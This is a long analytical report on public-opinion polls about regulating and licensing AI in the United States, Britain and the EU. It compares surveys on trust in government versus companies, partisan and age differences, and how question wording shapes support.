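Greeks would be more likely to trust a European regulator than a national one. About 40% trusted the EU to regulate AI, while only 22% trusted their own country. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans.

In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more concerned than excited about AI trusted their own country less to regulate it than people who were more excited than concerned. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most countries, which suggests that the partisan pattern in the United States is common.

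### Whether naming the government costs support

American Democrats are especially distrustful of the government on AI, but this doesn't seem to make them less willing to create a federal regulator. In February 2026, 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, while a separate survey by the Program for Public Consultation found that 85% supported a new federal agency for AI. If both samples represent the same population, at least 59% of Democrats held both views. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July survey, 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans.

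This comparison can't isolate the effect of distrust, because Democrats have other reasons to favour regulation. Comparing the same people's support for oversight by an independent body and by the federal government is more informative. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review of powerful AI systems, while 83% and 80% supported a federal power to block a risky system. Support fell by 8 points among Democrats and 7 among Republicans, although distrust of the Trump administration should have made the drop much larger among Democrats. The margins of error are several points for each party, so distrust may still have a modest effect, but the whole drop could be because blocking a system is a stronger power than reviewing it.

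Other polls suggest that naming the agency can reduce support by more. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, Democrats' support was 16 points lower for the federal government's existing testing than for a bill in Congress to require tests. In its 2024 survey on California's SB 1047, support was 21 points lower for a new state division to oversee compliance than for the bill's safety measures, mostly because more people were unsure. Those people may have wanted to know who would run the division. Both the federal testing and the state division still had majority support.

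None of these polls compared support for the same licence under two different issuers. Together, they suggest that doubts about government reduce support when a question mentions the current administration or proposes a new office, but that a majority usually remains in favour. A bill would have to name its regulator, so polls that don't name one probably overstate the support the bill would get.

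### Distrust of the companies

Distrust of AI companies helps explain why this majority persists. Respondents chose the government over the companies by wide margins when the AI Policy Institute asked who should lead on standards and when Verasight asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute. Many respondents in the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey found the objection about biased officials convincing but still supported government tests, perhaps because they would rather have a possibly biased official judge a product than the company that made it.

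But Pew found that more Americans doubted the government (67%) than the companies (59%), while a University of Southern California poll on data centres found the reverse. Pew asked whether the government would be effective and whether companies would be responsible, whereas the university asked whether each would act in society's best interest. People may doubt the government's competence more than the companies' but be more suspicious of the companies' motives. If so, they could reasonably choose the government as regulator despite having less confidence in it, because they may prefer an incompetent regulator to companies that police themselves.

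Opinion has also moved against the industry since 2019. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters in June 2026 considered big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% chose government. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. The 2026 lead is narrow, and Republicans and independents were split, so opinion is not settled. Suspicion of government is still widespread, and a campaign against "bureaucrats" would have an audience.

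### An independent regulator, a department or a private auditor

Independent experts are more popular than any government body in the polls that offer both. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, asked Americans in October to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry got 48%, a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

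| Survey and question | Independent experts or evaluators | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026: three most trusted to regulate AI | 48% | 33%, new federal agency | 21% |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025: trust to make decisions about AI | 43% | 20%, federal government | – |
| Verasight, June 2026: support for a role in AI safety | 89%, review before release | 80%, power to block a release | – |
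| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: who should lead on standards | – | 62% | 24% |
| Balara, December 2025: one body to regulate AI | – | 61%, Congress, states or president | 28% |

Independent experts lead by 9 to 23 points in the three polls that compare them with a government body. A new agency got 33%, but respondents were naming favourites from a list, and many who left it out would probably support it if a pollster proposed it alone.

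Experts can assess a model, but a public authority must hold the power to refuse or withdraw a licence. A commission with members from both parties, or the independent oversight body in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, could hold that power while keeping some of the experts' advantage. The 74% support for a "bipartisan" agency in the Harvard poll is consistent with this, though no poll has compared such a commission with an ordinary department.

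A government department is more clearly accountable, since its secretary answers to the president and voters know whom to blame. Its tie to the president also exposes it to partisan distrust. Only 11% of voters in the December Fox poll wanted the president to regulate AI. A licensing office in the Commerce Department would probably lose support from whichever party was out of power, though it might gain some from the president's own party, as federal testing did among Republicans.

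Private auditors would share experts' advantage in public trust only if people saw them as independent. Navigator asked about experts outside the industry, and Verasight asked about independent reviewers. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators. In Verasight's survey, 43% suspected companies of writing rules for their own benefit, and people with that suspicion may also distrust an auditor that a developer chooses and pays.

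## Support in the United States over time, by party and by age

Pew Research Center found that Democrats and Republicans swapped positions between 2024 and 2026 on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. If support for regulation itself changes as easily, a majority in one year is a poor predictor of opinion the next. Few polls can show whether it does, because pollsters rarely repeat a question word for word.

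### The majority in 2023

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Monmouth University asked adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Fifty-five percent were in favour and 41% were opposed. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put a very similar question to 2,444 adults in April. It estimated that 70% of the public would say yes, 21% would say no and 9% would say they didn't know.

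A 15-point rise in three months is possible, since technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI research. But the two surveys' results also differed widely on a question that wasn't about regulation. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in Monmouth's poll. Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to the population. It also offered more answer options on harm and good, and Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves. Because of these differences, it is impossible to tell how much of the 15 points was a change of opinion.

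Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports that 62% of 1,006 adults surveyed from 8 to 11 September favoured having a federal agency regulate the use of AI, while 38% were against. The question left out the comparison with drugs and had no "don't know" option.

A majority therefore supported some kind of federal AI regulator in 2023, but these polls differ too much from each other, and from later ones, to show whether support has grown. The University of Maryland's surveys did repeat some questions, and support on those was about as high in 2026 as in 2024.

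### What changed and what didn't

Four other organisations have each asked Americans the same question about AI at least twice. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults from a probability panel in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. Navigator Research asked a question in December 2025 and repeated it in October 2026. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports an Ipsos survey of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, that ended on 5 October 2026 and repeated questions from August 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) presents a series that Gallup has run with Bentley University since 2023.

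| Pollster | View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too much | 8% | 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
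| Reuters and Ipsos | AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk | Roughly 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Government should not use AI to choose military targets | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |

Only Annenberg and Navigator asked about regulation, and both found a small rise in support. In Gallup's series, Americans became 8 points more negative about AI from 2025 to 2026, but this only returned opinion to its 2023 level, so comparing just two points in time can mislead.

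Annenberg's result looks steadier than it is. Of its respondents, 1,241 took part in both waves, so the center could measure how far each person's own answer had moved. The share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points among them, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1, or a margin of 3.7 points either way. The width of that interval gives a rough idea of how many people changed their answer, because an average change is harder to pin down when many individuals move in opposite directions:

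share who switched ≈ ( *n* / design effect ) × ( margin / 1.96 )²

= ( 1,241 / 1.67 ) × ( 0.037 / 1.96 )² ≈ 26%

This assumes that the design effect for the whole sample also applies to the change. If it does, about 15% of people switched to "too little" in four months and 11% or 12% switched away from it. Some of them will have answered carelessly rather than changed their minds. Still, the total can stay almost the same even when many people hold the view loosely, and a campaign for or against a bill would target those people.

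### Mythos and the intrusions

Two events in 2026 might have been expected to raise support for regulation. In April, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos to a restricted group after finding that the model could spot security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. From July, companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer networks.

Annenberg surveyed people before and after the Mythos release. Between the two full samples, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2. The data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 7 points, so Mythos may have changed a few people's minds, but a surge of 10 points can be ruled out. Over the same months, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, with an interval from about 7 to 17, so the survey could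 detect a large shift in opinion and found none on regulation.

Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, before most of the disclosures about intrusions. Reuters/Ipsos polled people in August 2025, before either event, and in October 2026, after both. About the same share each time thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. Some opinions about AI did change, as opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose by 8 points, well outside the poll's margin of error. Perhaps people who already expected AI to escape control learned nothing new from the intrusions, while the rest saw them as ordinary hacking. Concern may also have risen and fallen between the two polls.

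Navigator's 6-point rise in demand for regulation is the best evidence of a change in opinion. If each of its surveys had about 1,000 respondents and a design effect like the AI Policy Institute's, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 6 points, so the rise is at the edge of what chance could produce. The rise also spans ten months that included job cuts, disputes over data centres and an election campaign. Navigator found a clearer increase in attention to AI, as the share of respondents who put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress went from 11% in August to 21% in October.

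Two later polls are weak evidence of a surge because their methods differed from those of earlier polls. Millman reports that 76% of respondents to the University of Southern California's October survey thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, 8 points more than in Annenberg's June–July wave. But the university used a different panel, and no earlier wave of its question is available for comparison. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its November exit poll that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Only 39% said so in Gallup's poll, but Gallup let people answer that the harm and good were equal, and 52% did. The CBS poll also covered voters rather than all adults.

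CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken after the intrusions, from 16 to 18 September, found that most wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely. Respondents worried about models acting on their own to harm people, but also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

### How far apart the parties are

Majorities of both parties want more regulation in every recent national poll that asks about it in general terms. Democrats are consistently keener.

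| Poll and view | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2023: support a federal agency to regulate AI | 76% | 59% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026: government has done too little | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: same question | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, October 2026: support stricter regulation | 80% | – | 61% |
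| Navigator Research, October 2026: want more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Millman, October 2026: government is doing too little | 86% | 72% | 68% |

Support for regulation was 22 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and 13 to 24 points higher in 2026, under Donald Trump. The questions differed, so these figures can't show a trend, but they suggest that Democrats' support is not just opposition to Trump. By contrast, the party with more confidence in the government changed with the presidency.

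Independents were the least supportive group in Navigator's poll, but not in Annenberg's or the University of Southern California's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also published two different figures for independents from the same survey. Its press release on the first wave, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), reports that 72% thought the government had done too little, while the later topline gives 61%. The topline groups independents with people who did not report a party, which may explain part of the difference. The group also has only 162 people, so its margin of error is about 10 points.

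Republicans seem to like specific safety rules more than "regulation". The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a May poll of Republicans by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Given three options, 71% preferred mandatory independent security testing, 17% preferred letting companies test voluntarily, and 12% preferred releasing the technology without prior testing. The question had no "not sure" option, but a month later the AI Policy Institute found almost the same support among Republicans, 72%, for a bill to require safety tests.

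Both figures are more than 10 points above the share of Republicans who said in Annenberg's summer survey that the government had done too little. Some Republicans evidently dislike the idea of more regulation but would still make companies test their models, which may be why the party gap changes so much with the format of the question. This suggests that supporters of a testing bill would do better among Republicans by describing the tests than by calling for regulation. Supporters of a licensing bill would find it harder to describe their proposal without sounding as if they were calling for regulation.

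### If party leaders took opposite sides

Neither party has a clear lead yet in public trust to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

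In its first wave, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, which the center presents as a sign of low polarisation. The gap was still 65 points, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better. The same respondents were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. Low polarisation here means that Americans are less divided about AI than about immigration, but they are still very divided when a question is about Trump and Harris.

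A question can also divide the parties without naming a politician if it raises an older partisan dispute. Vanderbilt asked whether the government should have its own AI experts or, because it is "already too big", rely on private contractors. Eighty-two percent of Democrats and 44% of Republicans chose government experts, a gap of 38 points. In the same survey, 71% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans supported breaking up the big AI companies, a gap of 4 points. Republican support for a licensing bill would probably depend heavily on whether the debate was about big government or big technology companies.

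Some other technologies have divided Americans by party, but not all. Opinion on Covid-19 vaccines split sharply by party after politicians and commentators took sides over the shots and mandates, although a Republican administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development. Genetically modified food has been controversial for decades without dividing voters much by party, and national leaders of the two parties have not made it a cause. This is consistent with the idea that voters follow their leaders, but two cases cannot prove it, and leaders also choose causes that already divide people.

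Data centres are a more recent test, because Trump has repeatedly supported building them. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose at least as fast among Republicans (from 39% to 54% between the two waves) as among Democrats (from 57% to 69%). In the November exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. This is good evidence that voters can ignore a leader, but data centres are an unusually favourable case. People can see and hear a data centre and blame it for their electricity bill, but few can judge a safety test for a frontier model, so voters would have more reason to rely on a politician they trust.

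Trump has also resisted limits on AI itself, but 61% of Republican voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted stricter regulation. They have heard mixed messages, though. Trump agreed on voluntary safety principles with the largest companies a few days before the poll ended, and his ally Steve Bannon has called for federal action. Only a third of Republicans thought the administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, so at least 28% of Republican voters wanted stricter regulation without faulting the administration. These voters would be the most likely to change their minds if Trump campaigned against a particular bill.

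Democrats and Republicans show some early signs of splitting over AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, about level with Republicans, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in Labow's survey thought AI was developing too fast. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris Poll, reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 but that their views had diverged by 2026. Its claim that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of the companies is hard to reconcile with its report that 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

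Without an experiment on party cues for frontier AI rules, the size of the risk is a matter of judgement, but a simple calculation gives some idea of how a partisan split could affect support. Republicans are about two-fifths of Annenberg's sample. If the share of them who think the government has done too little fell by half, from 58% to 29%, the national figure would fall by about 11 points, to 57%. A national majority could therefore survive a partisan split if Democrats and independents did not change their views. The split would do much more harm to a bill that needed Republican votes in Congress, because most Republican voters would no longer support it.

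### Why age gives conflicting results

In several polls, younger people are less enthusiastic about AI regulation than older people. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the report on its May survey of 1,002 voters, found that 69% of those under 30 considered it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. When voters had to choose a priority for regulation, 66% of the youngest and 88% of the oldest put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Probably fewer than 150 of the voters were under 30, so their figures could be off by 8 points or more, but chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap on priorities. In the University of Southern California's survey, 74% of millennials and Generation Z thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared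 with 79% of older generations.

Adults under 30 now view AI more negatively than adults overall, so the idea that young people like AI more is a less plausible explanation for the age gap in support than it was a few years ago. In Gallup's series, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, when the national figure was 39%. The national figure was about the same in 2023, so older adults must have become less negative. If people under 30 are a fifth of adults, the share among those aged 30 and over fell from about 43% to 37%. The share of young adults who did not trust companies at all to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% to 41% in a single year.

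Annenberg's results by age show how little dislike of AI has to do with support for regulation.

| Age | Government has done too little, February–March 2026 | Same, June–July 2026 | Used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, June–July | Expect a negative impact on the US, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 74% | 37% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 57% | 64% | 46% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 65% | 67% | 29% | 40% |
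| 65 and over | 73% | 70% | 21% | 30% |

The youngest adults were among the most supportive of regulation in both waves, and those aged 30 to 49 were the least supportive. In the first wave, support among those aged 30 to 49 was 16 points lower than among the oldest adults, with a margin of error of about 9 points. By the summer the gap had shrunk to 6 points, which could be due to chance.

People aged 30 to 49 also use AI the most, and heavy users are somewhat less likely to support regulation, at 63% in the summer wave compared with 71% of non-users. This explains only a small part of the age pattern. Heavy use is 25 points more common at 30 to 49 than at 65 and over, which, multiplied by the 8-point difference in support, accounts for 2 points. Fear of losing work doesn't explain the pattern either. In the first wave, 44% of those aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or hours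 to AI, far more than in any other age group, yet they were the least likely to want the government to do more.

The type of question probably matters more. Fox asked whether regulation was urgent and whether it should come before innovation, while Annenberg asked only whether the government had done enough. A 25-year-old can think the government has done too little about AI and still consider rent or wages more urgent, or hope to benefit from new products. Older people seem more willing to put caution first, even when they see less danger. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the oldest respondents were the most likely to support a pause in AI research, although they were less likely than the young to think AI might surpass human intelligence or cause extinction.

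The age gap may also be out of date. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, which covers the same survey as Labow's report, says that people under 30 were more concerned about AI than those aged 60 or older. CBS found in September that views on AI were not closely related to age. If young people keep turning against AI at the rate Gallup measured, a repeat of Fox's questions in 2027 may show a much smaller age gap.

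## Support in Britain, the European Union and other democracies

Outside the United States, the best evidence on public support for AI rules comes from Britain. British surveys consistently show that most people want laws on AI. The evidence is less clear on whether people want a regulator to approve AI systems, and a poll commissioned by the technology industry seems at first to contradict the other surveys.

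### The Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have surveyed the public together twice. They published both surveys under the title *How do people feel about AI?*, the second in 2025. Fieldwork for the first began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both surveys used panels that recruit people at random.

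| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | November–December 2022 | October–November 2024 |
| Sample | 4,010 adults in Great Britain | 3,513 adults in the United Kingdom |
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 62% | 72% |
| A way to appeal to a human against an AI decision would do so | 59% | 65% |
| An independent regulator should be most responsible for safe use | 41% | 58% |
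| The companies developing AI should be most responsible | From 17% of over-55s to 43% of those aged 18–24 | 58% |

Chance could explain only about 3 points of the 10-point rise in the share who mentioned laws, even if weighting had doubled the variance of each estimate. But the surveys also differed in ways that could have affected the result. Respondents ticked measures on a list, which had seven items in 2022 and eight in 2024. In 2022 everyone answered questions about using facial recognition to unlock a phone, and some answered questions about robotic vacuum cleaners. In 2024 everyone considered eight more serious uses, including mental health chatbots and decisions about welfare benefits, which may have made them keener on safeguards. The share who wanted a right of appeal rose too, so people may have ticked more items in general. The institutes describe comparisons between the two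 surveys as indicative, not conclusive.

Feeling more comfortable with AI is also different from supporting a law. Someone who would be uncomfortable with AI under any law may still want a strict one, but wouldn't have ticked that item. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) keeps to the wording of the question. But NatCen, the research centre that ran the second survey, reports in its summary *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that 72% "support laws regulating AI use", although respondents were asked what would make them more comfortable with AI.

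The rise in support for an independent regulator, from 41% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, is probably not a real trend. In 2022 people could choose up to two bodies from a list of seven. In 2024 four of the options (a regulator, the companies, international standards bodies and an oversight committee with citizen members) added up to about 180%. A two-choice limit caps the total at 200%, which would leave about 20% for the government, the organisations using AI, and scientists combined. In 2022 any three options together got at least 48%, because each got at least 16%. The 2024 survey therefore almost certainly allowed more choices, which would raise the figure for nearly every option. The companies' share also rose, to 58%, although it was no higher than 43% in any age group in 2022.

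In 2024, as many people held the companies responsible as held a regulator responsible. People aged 18 to 44 chose the companies more often, and those over 55 chose the regulator more often. In Northern Ireland, 48% chose a committee with citizen members, compared with 30% in England. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggest that people in Northern Ireland may be more familiar with citizens' assemblies or less trusting of other bodies. They interviewed only 156 people there, but an 18-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

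The second survey also asked how important it was for the government or regulators, "and not just private companies", to have certain powers over AI. Eighty-eight percent said it was important for them to have the power to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. At the time, British regulators had this power only in a few sectors, such as medical devices. The result is strong evidence that people don't want companies alone to make these decisions, but weaker evidence that they support licensing, which requires permission in advance.

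### Approval by a regulator

One item on the 2024 list, "assurance that the AI has been deemed acceptable by a government regulator", comes closer to licensing. People could tick it as something that would make them more comfortable. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the long-running British Social Attitudes series on public opinion, reports the results by political outlook. It uses the same respondents as the second Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, so it does not confirm that survey independently.

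The researchers placed respondents on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, and compared the third at each end of each scale.

| Would make them more comfortable with AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| A government regulator has found the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

In every group, approval by a regulator was 13 to 19 points less popular than laws, similar to the 16-point gap between licensing and a "safety regime" in the YouGov poll for ControlAI. Neither gap proves that people object to a regulator's veto. Some who ticked laws may have assumed a regulator would enforce them and seen no need to tick both. But these figures come from a probability sample and suggest a modest majority, well below the 80% or more that other British polls find for safety rules.

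After accounting for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills, Sippy and colleagues found that people on the right were still slightly less likely to tick either item. Income and digital skills seemed to matter more than politics. In the United States, Democrats were 13 to 24 points more likely than Republicans to want more regulation in 2026. The British gap on laws looks much narrower, at 6 points, but it compares left and right rather than parties. A British party leader who campaigned against a licence could divide voters in a way that a scale of general political values would not predict.

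In March 2023, the polling company Public First asked 2,000 British adults about a new agency for AI models, similar to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which decides which medicines may be sold in Britain. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62% were in favour. As in American polls, which often ask about an agency "like the FDA", the comparison leaves the new agency's powers unclear.

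### Newer polls on testing and the power to halt

The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, this time only about regulation. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, an article by one of the institute's directors, reports the main results:

- 89% agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down".
- 89% considered it important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% considered it not at all important.
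- 89% supported a power for government or regulators to halt the use and distribution of harmful tools.
- 82% supported mandatory safety testing.
- 38% thought that keeping pace with other countries mattered, "even if this means lighter rules".

Respondents could simply agree or disagree with each statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. That tendency would raise both the first and last figures, so if it were the main reason for the 89%, the 38% should have been much higher too. But at least 27% of the sample must have agreed with both statements, and it is hard to know what they would want from a law that delayed a British product while a foreign rival went on sale.

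A warning about delay is a weak test of support in Britain, as in the United States, because many people already want AI to slow down. In a survey from the same winter, 65% thought it was developing too fast and only 2% too slowly. The statement also covered all AI products and services, so the 89% includes people who were thinking of, say, a faulty medical chatbot and had no view on frontier models.

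CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports 89% support for a regulator with enforcement powers. According to Parker, the question behind that figure asked how important independent regulation was. People who consider it important may often support a new regulator too, but a person can think independence is important in any regulator without wanting a new one.

The survey about the pace of AI came from Diffusion, a research organisation whose report advises politicians on how to build support for AI regulation. Philanthropic donors paid for it and, according to the report, had no influence on the questions or findings. YouGov interviewed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, including extra people from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies, and weighting reduced this to a base of 2,774. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, about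 the same as for a simple random sample of 1,300 people.

Diffusion asked people to choose between two statements on each of six subjects. It describes these as choices between safety and economic opportunity, but only some of them fit that description. The table shows the lead for the option that Diffusion calls protective.

| Subject | Protective option | Alternative | Lead | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
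| Oversight | Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems | Trust companies to manage safety voluntarily | 68 points | 11% |
| Copyright | No training on creators' work without permission and payment | Lawful access, to keep the UK competitive | 53 points | 14% |
| American technology | Relying on it makes the UK too dependent | Relying on it keeps the UK at the cutting edge | 53 points | 16% |
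| Children | Tighter restrictions or a ban | Access for learning and creativity | 44 points | 11% |
| Digital identity | No national digital ID, because of tracking | Make it easier to prove who you are online | 16 points | 14% |
| Health records | No sharing with private companies, even if anonymised | Sharing anonymised data to develop treatments | 7 points | 11% |

The question on oversight is the most relevant to licensing. Seventy-eight percent chose government powers, including 44% who strongly preferred them, and 10% chose voluntary management by companies. The voluntary option was fairly worded, since it gave a reason to leave companies alone (avoiding delay from "bureaucracy"). But it was the weakest policy available, so people who wanted only compulsory tests probably chose the government powers. The government option also combined three powers and applied them to systems already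 described as risky.

The question on digital identity makes the 78% more convincing. On that question, 51% chose the protective option, which meant denying the state a power, and 35% chose the alternative, so respondents did not welcome every increase in government control. In the same survey, 80% did not trust the government to control AI, including 48% who did not trust it at all. Yet 85% chose strong laws to force companies to make AI safe, while 10% chose to trust companies to innovate responsibly. At least 65% must therefore have both wanted strong laws and doubted that the government could control AI. British opinion resembles American opinion in this respect. However, regulating AI is easier than controlling it, and people might have more confidence in the government's ability to regulate.

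It is less clear that people want these laws mainly for frontier models. When Diffusion asked about particular dangers, 77% were extremely or very concerned about fake photographs and videos, and 64% about the loss of privacy, compared with 53% for AI taking control of nuclear weapons and 52% for AI creating biological weapons. A government could respond to the two most common worries with laws on deepfakes and personal data, without regulating the companies that train the largest models, and many people would count that as making AI safe.

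### Whether British support is rising

Stone presents the 85% support for strong laws as the latest in a series of figures that has been rising for years, after 62% and 72% in the Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys and 89% in the institute's later poll. But these figures come from three different questions. The 62% and 72% said they would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws, the 89% agreed that products should wait until someone had proved them safe, and the 85% preferred laws to trusting companies. The results would probably have differed by about as much if the pollsters had asked all these questions in the same week.

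Worry about AI may have risen more slowly than support for laws governing it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. Each poll surveyed about 2,000 people, so a 4-point change is close to what chance could produce. Evidence of rising support for laws is also limited, because only the Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys have included nearly the same question about laws twice.

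British support for AI rules was already high at the end of 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and no later survey suggests a fall. Support therefore probably does not depend on a recent scandal.

### The industry's poll

In February 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, published a poll of British voters by the research company Freshwater Strategy. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports that a majority would be concerned if Britain had stricter AI rules than other countries, at the risk of slowing innovation and losing companies, skilled people or investment. The announcement does not give the size of the majority.

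The same person could easily give both this answer and the one Diffusion found two months earlier, even though they sound like opposites. A voter might want every country to test powerful models but worry about Britain doing it alone. People also often worry about the drawbacks of policies they support. A driver can worry about the cost of a safer car and still want the law to require airbags. To learn which consideration matters more, a pollster has to make people weigh them against each other.

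The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll came closer to doing this, and only 38% put keeping up with other countries ahead of stricter rules. If both polls describe the same public, more than 12% of people are concerned about Britain regulating more than its rivals but would not accept lighter rules to keep up. The share could be much larger, since CCIA's majority may be well over 50%. However, the institute's statement did not mention companies leaving the country, and a specific loss of jobs or investment might persuade more people to accept lighter rules.

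Freshwater's question, as CCIA describes it, also drew attention to only one kind of harm. A majority would probably also be concerned if Britain regulated AI less than other countries and exposed people to products banned elsewhere. No pollster seems to have asked both questions, so Freshwater's result shows little more than that people dislike the idea of losing investment.

The two polls differ more sharply on copyright, mostly because of their wording. CCIA reports that supporters of letting AI models learn from publicly available online content outnumbered opponents by 14 points, and by 37 points among people who use AI. In Diffusion's survey, people who wanted to restrict such training outnumbered those who wanted to allow it by 53 points. Freshwater gave websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images as examples of the content. Diffusion mentioned copyrighted material and creators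 being asked for permission and paid. Using an artist's work without paying sounds like theft in a way that "learning" from a forum does not, though a law might have to treat both the same way.

CCIA's members would benefit from lighter rules and Diffusion's report argues for stronger ones, so each had a reason to prefer its own wording. Results that go against a sponsor's interests are more persuasive. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, worked with Ipsos in mid-2025 to survey 3,727 UK adults from a probability panel. According to Stone, most thought the government, not companies, should be primarily responsible for making sure AI is safe. Thirty-nine percent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity.

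The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* adds that people who have had good experiences with AI still worry about its effects on society. This weakens the argument by CCIA, a trade body, that the case for lighter regulation will grow stronger as more people use AI. CCIA expects this because users are more positive about the policies it tested. Users may well become more relaxed about training data but still want someone to check the most dangerous models.

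### The European Union, Australia and elsewhere

A question about licensing would mean something different in the European Union, because the EU's AI Act already places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. A British respondent who wants binding rules is asking for a new law, while a German or French respondent who gives the same answer may be content with the existing one, want it enforced more strictly, or not know that it exists. Parker points out that the EU has also been moving towards lighter regulation. The most useful European question would therefore offer a choice between keeping the present rules and timetable, delaying them, and also requiring approval before release.

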